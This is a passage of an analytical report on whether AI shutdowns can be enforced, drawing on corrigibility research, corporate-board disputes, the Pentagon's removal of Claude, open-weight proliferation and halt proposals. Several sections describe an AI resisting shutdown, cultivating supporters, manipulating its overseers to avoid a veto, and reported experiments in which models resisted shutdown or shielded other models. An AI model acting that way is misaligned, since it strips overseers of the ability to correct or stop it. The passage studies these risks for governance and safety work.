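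2. Some people gain from the system and control something that the overseer needs.
3. These people can act together, or are powerful enough separately.
4. They can succeed even if the system does nothing to resist.

If all four are true of a system, its corrigibility does not guarantee that the overseer can shut it down for good.

At the moment of removal, the first premise is weaker for AI than for executives. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it needed hundreds of people to keep working for his successor. Stopping a model on the developer's own computers may take only a few engineers, and *Human Control* allows for a command that cuts the power whatever the system decides. Afterwards, though, everyone who could restart the model has to refrain, and the number of such people depends on who has copies of the model and computers that can run it.

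There is good evidence for the second premise, since GPT-4o's subscribers valued the model and paid the company that withdrew it. A developer's staff and investors may have even more at stake. But a model may also endanger the people who gain from it, and they could change sides if they believed the danger was real. An AI system that had visibly hurt people might have few defenders left, as Cruise did after one of its driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian.

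The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Subscribers got GPT-4o back in August 2025 but failed in February 2026. Each subscriber could cancel without waiting for others, which makes collective action easier for customers than for employees. If an overseer depends on a single large customer or supplier, no coordination is necessary.

Company disputes are poor evidence for the fourth premise, because the executives took part in the efforts to reinstate them. Altman exchanged messages with Murati and Microsoft throughout the negotiations, and a judge concluded that Arthur T. Demoulas had discussed a walkout at Market Basket before his dismissal. Teresa Sullivan is a better example, because she had agreed to resign from the University of Virginia before the faculty revolted. Saccharin is an even better example, because a sweetener cannot resist a ban and Congress still stopped the FDA from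 imposing one.

The argument therefore shows that a corrigible system can survive a shutdown order, but not that it is likely to. It also gives no reason to neglect corrigibility, because an overseer facing determined supporters would be even worse off if the system helped them.

Two differences between software and people favour the overseer. First, an executive can join a rival employer and take the staff along, which was the main threat at OpenAI, but a model cannot. If the developer holds the only copy, the model's supporters have nowhere to follow it and can only press the developer to bring it back. Second, the developer does not need the model's consent. In Hart and Moore's analysis, an investor is in a weak position because nobody can own another person's skills. A model's abilities are in its weights, which a company can own and lock away. An overseer whose most valuable asset is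 a model would therefore keep more of the company's value after a walkout than OpenAI's board could have expected to.

Both advantages depend on control of the weights. If a supporter has another copy, the model can in effect work for a rival. Unlike an executive, it can do so while the developer is still running the original.

### Whose instruction to restart counts?

The four conditions refer throughout to "programmers", as if the programmers and the overseer were always on the same side. But at OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the employees, including those who built the models, signed a letter demanding that the board, the overseer in this case, step down. If the dispute had been over shutting down a model, a system corrigible towards its programmers could have met all four conditions by helping them restart it.

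*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how autonomous AI systems fail, distinguishes corrigible systems, which defer to legitimate principals, from submissive ones, which follow anybody's instructions. An autonomous system usually has several principals, meaning parties with a claim on its behaviour, including its developer, the organisation that deploys it and its users. A submissive system would switch off for the overseer and start work again for the first supporter who asked, whereas a corrigible one would have to recognise that the supporter had no right to restart it.

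Engineers alone cannot settle which principal takes precedence when orders conflict. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June 2026, Anthropic complied, so the models never faced conflicting orders. Had the company defied the government, a system would have stopped only if it put the law ahead of its developer.

A system that refused to work after an unauthorised restart would extend corrigibility beyond shutdown. But it would have to know that the restart was unauthorised. A model loaded from its saved weights has no memory of the shutdown, and the person who loads it can choose not to mention it. That person could also retrain the model to stop refusing.

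### May a corrigible system cultivate supporters?

A system could make itself hard to remove by winning people over, even if it left its programmers and its off switch alone. Read literally, the condition against manipulation does not forbid this, because it covers only the manipulation of programmers. A system that urged its users to campaign against a shutdown would be manipulating its users, not its programmers.

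The condition about preserving the programmers' ability to shut the system down is more promising, but it depends on what counts as an ability. If the switch only has to work, a system with a million angry defenders meets the condition. Cultivating supporters violates it if programmers must also be able to make a shutdown last, but so does being useful, because people will defend anything that helps them enough. A rule against ever making shutdown harder would therefore exclude most useful products.

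*Human Control* addresses part of the problem, which is that an obedient system could avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that even a vigilant person would not ask it to stop. It therefore requires a system to be "cautious", meaning that switching it off must not leave people worse off than some neutral starting point. This allows a system to be valuable but not to make people dependent on it. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year before it adopts an AI system and 150 with it. The system passes the test if earnings would return to 100 after a shutdown, but fails if they would fall to 60 because the firm has dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

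*Human Control* acknowledges that a system could pass all the paper's tests and still manipulate people about matters other than shutdown, as long as it did enough good to compensate. For instance, it might cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. The tests also apply only to a particular person and interaction, so a system that dealt honestly with its overseer could pass them while using a following it had cultivated elsewhere to undermine that overseer.

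*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that even a benevolent AI could have an incentive to avoid a human veto. An AI that faces a veto can comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the veto, or take it away from them. One whose goal is human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, but it could still gain by making a veto less likely, because overseers sometimes intervene for reasons unrelated to welfare, such as legal liability.

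Clark also explains why the harm of manipulating overseers might not deter a system from doing it. Suppose that 1,000 people can stop a system that serves 8 billion. If its goal is to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, and the manipulation harms only the overseers, even ruining all 1,000 lives would reduce total welfare by only about one part in 8 million. The conclusion does not follow if the goal values people's control over the system in itself, or if manipulating the overseers leaves everyone worse off.

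This argument applies only to an AI that treats its goal and competence as settled and sees no benefit in correction. Clark accepts that nobody knows how common such systems are. An AI with the uncertainty that the off-switch game requires would want its overseers to keep their veto. The argument still shows that an AI can mean well towards people in general without respecting the few who oversee it on their behalf.

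Clark's distinction between trust and capture suggests a limit on how a system may deal with its supporters. Overseers trust a system when they intervene less because they see it accurately and have decided that it deserves confidence. The system has captured them when they intervene less because it has distorted their information, limited their options or disrupted their ability to coordinate. By this standard, a system may do good work that people then want to keep, but it may not exaggerate the harm a shutdown would do to its users, or organise them so that the overseer can no longer risk shutting it down.

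The standard would be difficult to apply, since a public that is grateful to a system can look the same from outside as one the system has recruited. Designers could at least extend the ban on manipulating programmers to cover anyone who might affect a shutdown. The extended ban would apply to a system that lied to its users about its retirement, but not to one that told them the truth warmly and often because doing so made them loyal.

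### Is corrigibility worth its cost?

Thorstad questions whether corrigibility is as hard to achieve as this research suggests, at least where it matters most. The standard argument is that staying on helps a system achieve almost any goal. But a system may have several goals, and some, such as respecting people's wishes, could outweigh its reasons to stay on. Its proponents also have to show that a system would resist shutdown even when staying on would lead to a catastrophe, which would itself frustrate many goals.

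Thorstad has a similar objection to using Thornley's first theorem as evidence of catastrophic danger. The theorem describes what a system prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, and a request can change that preference. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an AI that receives an urgent request to shut down learns that people expect something terrible if it continues. It would resist only if it were badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them.

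Another formal argument assumes that a system is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, however strangely that goal would make it behave in new situations. Thorstad finds this implausible, because current models apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

These objections show that the theorems alone do not establish a high risk of catastrophe, but not that the risk is low. Carey's faulty AI also receives a clear instruction to stop, and ignores it because an error has distorted its idea of what people want. How often real systems will fail this way is an empirical question. In experiments, some current models have resisted shutdown or protected other models from it, but Thorstad considers the evidence on resistance too narrow to support conclusions about catastrophes.

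The difficulty matters because solutions can make a system less useful. Thorstad's example is a method that Cullen and colleagues developed from Thornley's work, which trains a system to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Such a system has no reason to resist shutdown to gain time, but it also does not seek more time when that would be valuable. Suppose that it could collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. A system that chose each half the time would collect 50.5 on average, while an ordinary one would choose the long run and collect 100. The loss grows without limit as the number of coins in the longer run increases. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax" and thinks that developers should know how likely resistance is before they accept them.

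Developers should also know how likely supporters are to undo a shutdown. In the extended off-switch game, let *r* be the probability that they do, and suppose that making the AI corrigible lowers its performance by 1 and that pressing the switch carries no penalty. Waiting for the overseer is then worth 5 − 4*r*, compared with 2 for an AI that ignores the overseer, so corrigibility is worthwhile only if *r* is below 0.75. A developer that expects supporters to undo most shutdowns has less reason to build a system that accepts them.

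But corrigibility also covers corrections that leave the system running, and supporters may not fight those as hard. OpenAI had already given in to pressure to restore GPT-4o, but it kept its policy of moving sensitive conversations away from the model despite a petition. If smaller corrections are more likely to last, a corrigible system could be worth building even for an overseer that doubts it could ever switch the system off for good.

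## Whether an AI shutdown can be enforced

A corrigible model will let people switch it off, but people still have to do so and keep it off. Whether an overseer can enforce a shutdown against people who want the system running depends mainly on who holds the weights, who owns the computers and how badly the users need the model.

### Who has to cooperate

An AI model is easiest to stop when only its developer has a copy and customers use it over the internet. A few engineers can end everyone's access, as Anthropic's engineers did with Fable 5 in June 2026. A government that wants to stop such a model has to order only one company, which it can fine or take to court.

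Many developers also rely on cloud companies, which own large numbers of the specialised chips that AI needs and sometimes sell access to the model themselves. These developers need the cloud companies' cooperation to stop a model everywhere. If a developer refuses to stop its model, a government can order the cloud company to stop the machines instead.

Some customers run a model on closed systems that the developer cannot reach. The US military used Claude in this way, according to an August 2026 ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Once the military or its contractors had installed the model, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what people asked it. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited certain uses, but the company had no technical means of enforcing them. If it had discovered a dangerous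 fault in an installed model, it could only have told the military and offered a replacement.

With open weights, every holder of a copy has to cooperate, and nobody has a complete list of the holders.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Who could restart it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own computers | The developer | The developer |
| A cloud company's computers | The developer or the cloud company | The developer, there or at another cloud company |
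| A customer's closed system | The customer or its contractor | The customer or its contractor |
| Anywhere, from downloaded weights | Each holder, but only for their own copies | Any holder who kept a copy |

### Why one company's withdrawal does not bind others

An order binds only the people it is addressed to, so other developers are free to release what one company decides to withhold. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too capable at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations. By September, an American developer had found that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks by itself at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026). Anyone could download the Zhipu model, and removing its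 safeguards cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.

Anthropic's restriction gave defenders about five months to find and repair weaknesses in their software, but it could not stop another company from building a similar model and publishing the weights. US sanctions did not stop this either. Zhipu was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but the list only restricts exports to a company, so Americans could still download from it.

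The more holders a model has, the less likely it is that every copy will be deleted, even if nearly all of the holders are willing to obey. Suppose each holder deletes its copy on request with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is 99 percent with one holder, 37 percent with 100, and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000.

Real holders do not decide independently, because a convincing warning could persuade most of them at once, but it would not persuade criminals. In autumn 2026 somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Someone who has a model for such attacks will keep it even if the developer or a government asks them to give it up.

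### Companies that rely on a model

Even users who are willing to obey may need a long time to do so. The House report, which the Republican chairs of the two committees published on 20 November 2026, examined how American companies had come to use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of these models, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

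Neither company had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one. A government usually cuts off a foreign supplier by blocking contracts, payments or shipments, and here there were none to block. Alibaba could not take Qwen away from Airbnb either. To remove the models, the US government would have to order each American company that uses them to do so.

It would also have to find those companies. The committee chairs point out that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The report's 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, a much narrower step than removing them from the economy.

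Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarised the report as warning that a full removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In their foreword, however, the chairs take those figures from the history of telephone network equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about the equipment in 2012, carriers kept buying it, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs write that replacing AI models "can take months of work".

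For a single company, months is the better-supported estimate of how long replacement would take. Replacing a network radio means sending someone to a tower, whereas replacing a model means changing software and then testing whether everything built around it still works. Years would be plausible for the whole economy, because officials would first have to find out which products contain the models. The chairs also want Congress to support American open-weight models, so they have a reason to stress the danger of waiting. But they concede that no American open-weight model yet matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. A ban would therefore leave people without a good substitute, as the proposed ban on saccharin would have.

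### Removing Claude from the US military

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, spent much of 2026 removing Claude, an AI model it had used since 2024 and had come to rely on. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months. About an hour later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, a legal status that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. He also ordered military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. On 5 March the department's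 chief information officer gave its units 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

Among civilian agencies, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once and the Treasury removed it within a week. But the military was using Claude in its operations in Iran. The Next Web (2026) reported that Claude was one of the main tools in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which operators in the Middle East used to manage data. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that even starting the transition there would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

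On 10 September, nine days after the deadline, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo (2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had reasons to present the change as painless, since Palantir sells Maven and Michael had helped to justify the ban.

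The removal took about seven months under favourable conditions. The military's leaders wanted Claude removed, other companies had models ready to replace it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help with the move. An overseer with reluctant users and no substitute should expect removal to take longer.

The department took seven months to replace Claude while continuing to operate, but the military could have stopped using it sooner. If officials had believed that Claude was about to cause a disaster, they could have switched it off that day and done without it. Dependence on a system therefore makes an immediate shutdown disruptive but not impossible, and an overseer will be more willing to accept the disruption when the danger looks more serious and more certain. Michael concluded that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without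 the dispute.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But she accepted that the department could choose its own AI supplier.

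The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The judges acknowledged that Anthropic would probably suffer financial harm, but they would not make the military keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

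The removal from military systems has held so far, but the wider ban has not. Lin was reviewing the orders under existing law, so her ruling was not a reversal in the sense used for OpenAI or TikTok. The case also provides little evidence of what determined supporters can do, because the department was mainly stopping its own use of a product, for reasons unrelated to Claude escaping control. Other customers could still use it, and so could the department's contractors in their work for other clients.

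The dispute showed that a government can obstruct a shutdown as well as order one. Three days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. Trump then threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it was not helpful during the phase-out. A developer that discovered a danger in its model and wanted to withdraw it from the military overnight could face similar threats.

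The appeals court also took seriously Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. An organisation that relies on a model is at risk if someone else can shut the model down. Such customers have good reason to insist on copies that the developer cannot reach, and each such copy makes it harder for the developer to enforce a later shutdown.

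### What laws require

The two laws that Hegseth used deal with the security of government purchases and weren't written for stopping a dangerous AI model. California's SB 1047 would have dealt with shutdown directly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 for singling out models by size and cost. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. That meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them. Companies renting out very large computing clusters would have needed a way to shut off the machines rented by customers who were training such models.

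SB 1047 mostly left developers to decide whether to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued over violations and asked a court for an injunction, but no official could simply have ordered a shutdown. The requirement applied only to models under the developer's control, which was realistic because a company can't be made to switch off computers it does not own. Downloaded copies would therefore not have been covered. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, so the bill's drafters had foreseen that people could come to depend on a model.

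The state laws that followed do not require an off switch. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish plans and to report incidents within 72 hours. Officials can seek fines from companies that break these rules. But neither act lets officials order a model shut down, even if they learn from an incident report that it is dangerous, so the developer still decides whether to turn it off.

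The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The provider would have to obey, but if the model's weights were already public, it could do little more than stop distributing the model and ask people to delete their copies.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI. Congress would make the decision in advance, so developers would have to stop even if no official had found a particular model dangerous. The bill has not become law. If it did, it would bind companies that American courts can reach, but the US government would need other countries' help to stop development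 in places such as China.

### Proposals for stopping AI everywhere

If a dangerous model has spread, or if many companies are about to build one, governments might want to stop everyone's AI activity at once. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) compared five plans for doing this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for preparing a worldwide halt. They found that all five plans require substantial control over AI chips, whether by tracking the chips, monitoring data centres or restricting manufacture. Most also require limits on who can obtain the weights of powerful models.

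Barnett and colleagues rated each measure by how ready the technology is:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| High: no technical obstacle | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, closing chip factories in a way other countries can verify |
| Medium: significant effort needed | Securing weights against theft, gathering AI chips into a few registered data centres |
| Low: not even a working prototype, or important details undefined | Chips that report their location or enforce limits on their use, models that run only on particular hardware |

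Most of the plans depend on at least one measure with low readiness. The ratings also cover only technology, so tracking the location and employers of important researchers is rated high even though many countries would find it much harder to accept than data centre inspections.

One of the plans avoids many of these difficulties by stopping production of new advanced chips. Only a few dozen factories make them, and rival governments could check fairly easily that those factories were idle. This could delay more powerful systems, but it would not stop a model already running on existing chips.

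Barnett and colleagues write that, in an emergency, shutting down an AI system confined to data centres is "relatively technically straightforward". If the system has spread to large numbers of personal computers, finding every copy might be effectively impossible, and they are unsure whether any method could shut it down. They acknowledge that a halt would give international authorities much more power over AI and delay some of its benefits, but they argue for acting early because controls imposed after dangerous systems have spread would have to be far more intrusive.

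MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance research separates the ability to halt AI development from the decision to halt it. In the scenario MIRI considers most promising, governments first build an "off switch" and may or may not use it later. Countries that disagree about the danger might still agree to build the switch. But they would then have to agree again, possibly in a hurry, on when to use it, and by then more people would depend on the systems it would stop.

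Michael Vermeer's November 2025 paper for RAND, an American research organisation, is a preliminary look at the most extreme case, an AI that has escaped control and spread around the world. It examines three options that the United States could, in theory, use alone and at short notice: disabling electronics over large areas with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI systems to fight the escaped one. None would be reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). The damage to everyone else could be catastrophic, and the electromagnetic pulse might provoke nuclear retaliation. The internet is so decentralised that shutting it all down would be nearly impossible.

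These options would be even less useful against people who simply want to keep a model running. They would harm everyone, including people who supported the shutdown, so a government could not credibly threaten to use them in anything short of a catastrophe. Another RAND publication, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), focuses on earlier and less drastic steps. It recommends that developers prepare ways to contain a system quickly and that governments help protect model weights.

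### Why enforcement could be easier than for other products

There is a good argument that AI is easier to control than most products. Advanced models need specialised chips, which come from a few dozen factories and mostly end up in large data centres. These are expensive, use enormous amounts of electricity and are hard to hide. A government enforcing a ban on a drug or a sweetener may have to watch thousands of shops and millions of homes, but it could put inspectors in every large data centre.

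This argument applies to open-weight models too. Anybody can download the weights, but few people own enough hardware to serve a powerful model to millions of users. Airbnb's copies of Qwen, for example, run on servers in the United States, where American authorities can reach them. Suppose people send an open-weight model a billion requests a day and large data centres handle 98 percent of them. A ban that worked only in those data centres would cut the total to 20 million requests a day.

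Whether that is enough depends on whether the harm requires wide use or only one copy. If a model is dangerous because hundreds of millions of people take bad advice from it, removing 98 percent of its use removes most of the danger. But if a single user could attack a power grid with it, the remaining copies may be almost as dangerous as all of them together.

Inspectors can find a data centre without knowing which models its customers are running. Barnett and colleagues give software for monitoring AI workloads a low readiness rating and note that it may be easier to evade than other controls. Switching off the whole building would work, but it would also stop every other customer's systems, possibly including a hospital's or a bank's. Improvements in AI methods could make enforcement harder by letting people run equally capable models on less hardware. If those models could eventually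 run on personal computers, a government would have to monitor those computers as well.

Concentration also affects how much influence the supporters have. If three cloud companies run a model, a government has to give only three orders to shut it down. But each company may supply the government's own computers, employ thousands of voters and have the money for a long legal fight.

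## Making removals harder to undo, and the case against it

An overseer can arrange in advance to depend less on the people who might oppose a removal, even though a board cannot make its staff dislike a popular chief executive and a government cannot easily change who owns the data centres. Every such arrangement has a drawback, and most also make it harder to correct a mistaken removal.

### Reasons, successors and suppliers

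An overseer that publishes its reasons no longer depends on staff taking its word. OpenAI's board gave employees one sentence about Altman's candour, which they had to weigh against what they knew of him. But a fuller statement may identify the people who gave evidence, lead the dismissed executive to sue or, in the case of an AI model, help criminals exploit the fault. A board can lower these risks by first suspending the executive, then hiring an outside firm to check the evidence, and then publishing a summary that protects witnesses. Market Basket's directors roughly followed the first two steps in 2025.

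A successor who is ready to serve makes the overseer less dependent on the person it removes. But a candidate who learns of a planned removal may warn the chief executive. Every company needs a plan for its chief executive's sudden death or illness, so a board can prepare a deputy every year without revealing a plan to remove anyone. It still has to guess whether the deputy would serve after a contested dismissal. A well-prepared deputy is also a rival, and some chief executives will drive such people out. For an AI model, the successor is another model, and an organisation that wants one ready has to pay for and test two systems at once.

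Agreements with suppliers could have helped OpenAI's board more than anything else. Microsoft could have promised in advance to keep serving the company whoever ran it, and not to hire its staff for six months after a dismissal. A supplier would want something in return for the first promise, perhaps a say in the decisions it was agreeing to respect. The second promise has more serious problems, because agreements not to hire can break competition law, they restrict employees who have done nothing wrong, and they do not stop other companies from hiring the same staff.

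Long contracts with suppliers also make a company depend on the income that pays for them. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would come to about $42 billion a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand, enough for about three years of those payments if it earned nothing and spent nothing else. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which would cut that time by about half. On these figures, Anthropic could afford to stop selling a model for some months, but not indefinitely. A right to suspend payments during a safety pause would help, though suppliers would charge for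 it.

### Paying staff differently

If owning shares leads employees to support whatever raises the share price, an overseer could change how it pays them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the Harvard Law Review chapter that introduced the idea of superstakeholders, considers two ways to do this.

One proposal is to link share awards to safety. Companies already give executives "performance share units", which typically pay out a variable number of shares after three years. An AI company could pay more shares if it met its safety goals and fewer if accidents happened. The chapter identifies two problems. The first is that safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it has great influence over pay. A board that is itself drifting towards profit should not be trusted with this, and an outside referee would be better. The second is that some dangers may take decades to appear, and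 few people would accept a job that made them wait that long for their pay.

Third, such awards may not change what employees want during a crisis. Suppose an employee will receive 1,000 shares if the company meets its safety goals and 500 if it does not, and each share is worth $100. The board dismisses the chief executive, and the staff expect the share price to fall to $20 if the dismissal stands. Even if forcing a reversal counted as missing the goals, the employee would get 500 shares worth $50,000 by forcing it and 1,000 shares worth $20,000 by accepting the dismissal.

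The chapter's other proposal is to raise money through unusual kinds of debt and pay staff and suppliers in cash. A company would not have to repay "corporate social responsibility bonds" if it met its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper", or FLY paper, is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Both penalize the owners if the company drifts from its mission, because the company has to repay the bonds or the owners' shares are diluted.

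But the penalty must be large compared with the loss that a removal threatens to cause. If a company worth 86 has issued bonds for 10, and its owners expect to lose 76 unless the board backs down, they will still want the board to back down, even though the company must then repay the 10. Somebody must also decide whether the company has met its goals. The main problem the chapter raises is that too few investors might buy such debt, especially from a private company, which cannot sell it to the general public. This is less of an obstacle for Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly, but nobody knows how many ordinary investors would lend on these terms.

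If a board paid employees in cash instead of shares, they might care less about the dismissal but find it easier to leave, because shares give them a reason to stay.

### Requiring a second approval

A board could also bind itself not to reinstate anyone without another body's consent, so supporters would have to win over both. If a board under pressure gives in 80 percent of the time, and the second body would independently agree to a reinstatement half the time, the chance of reversal falls from 80 percent to 40 percent.

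This works only if the two bodies depend on different people. If both fear the collapse of the same company, the second will usually agree when the first does, and the chance of reversal stays near 80 percent. The best candidates, such as a court or a public official, therefore have little to lose from a walkout, but they are also likely to know the least about the company.

Requiring a second approval also protects bad removals. If the second body cannot tell a mistaken removal from a justified one, it will block half the reinstatements that ought to go ahead. A waiting period is a milder version of the same idea. A 30-day wait before any reinstatement would have given OpenAI's board time to publish its reasons, but the staff might have left before it ended.

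### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has a second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board but does not approve reinstatements. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust can also remove the directors it elects, and it is designed to insulate its trustees from any financial interest in the company. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

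Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes how the company divided up control before it sold shares to the public in November 2026:

| Holder | What the shares carry |
|---|---|
| The trust | One share that elects a majority of the board, with no expiry date |
| A company owned by the seven founders | One share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else |
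| The public, staff and founders | Ordinary shares that together carry at most 49.9 percent |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google | Shares with no vote, except where the law requires one |

If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share of the vote, it is split in the same proportion as the ordinary votes. Their share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. According to the filing, public shareholders will generally be unable to affect any vote. Amazon and Google cannot vote a removal down either, but their influence comes from Anthropic's need for their computers rather than from their shares.

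On paper, the trust's directors could dismiss the chief executive, and investors could not vote them out, but their majority has been fragile. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) pointed out in early October that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. If the trust's three remaining directors had disagreed with the other three, he would have had the deciding vote. The trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and Mowshowitz thinks they look more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

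Stockholders can overrule the trust itself. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust's legal advisers wrote that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend its terms without the trustees' consent. They called this "a kind of failsafe" and said that the required majority would grow over time, but not how large it was. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* therefore objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. As loops notes, the company's charter contains no way to dismantle the trust without its consent, so the power must come from the trust agreement, which is not public.

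The founders' new share of the votes may have changed who can use the power to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can do so if the employees side with them. Suppose the agreement requires 75 percent of all votes and counts the founders' share like any other. The founders would have 50.1 percent and need another 24.9 percent, about half of the remaining votes. The other shareholders could not reach 75 percent, or any threshold above 49.9 percent, without the founders. Investors could then use a power meant to protect them from the trustees only with the consent of the founders, who include the chief executive whom the trust's directors might want to dismiss.

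Anthropic has also loosened some of its promises about stopping. It used to pause work on a model that it considered potentially dangerous. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company announced in February 2026 that it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, by October the company was treating slower development as something for the whole industry to agree on, not a step it would take alone. No model was paused at the time and the company was changing its own policy for the future, so this was not a reversal. But it shows how little a voluntary commitment binds the organisation that made it. The company's reasoning is plausible, since a pause at one company may achieve little if its competitors carry on.

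### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI's present arrangement differs from Anthropic's mainly because public officials helped design it. In December 2024 the company announced a plan for its charity to give up control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the charity and whose approval it needed. In October 2025 they accepted a structure in which the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business. The business is a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic.

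Fried and Reiter, legal scholars at Harvard, describe the conditions the attorneys general set. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model is within the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. A majority of the company's directors must be independent of its management.

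Shareholders have little formal power to undo a decision made under these rules. Holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months, but the foundation can immediately choose their replacements. Directors who put safety before profit are also protected from lawsuits.

These rules make a halt lawful and protect it from investors' votes, but the board that dismissed Altman already had both advantages. It lost because it needed the staff and Microsoft, and the new structure doesn't change that. Fried and Reiter expect the present directors to be less willing to stop a project because engineers could take it to another company. The foundation is also not very independent of the company. In spring 2026 all but one of its directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so mostly the same people would have to resist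 pressure at both.

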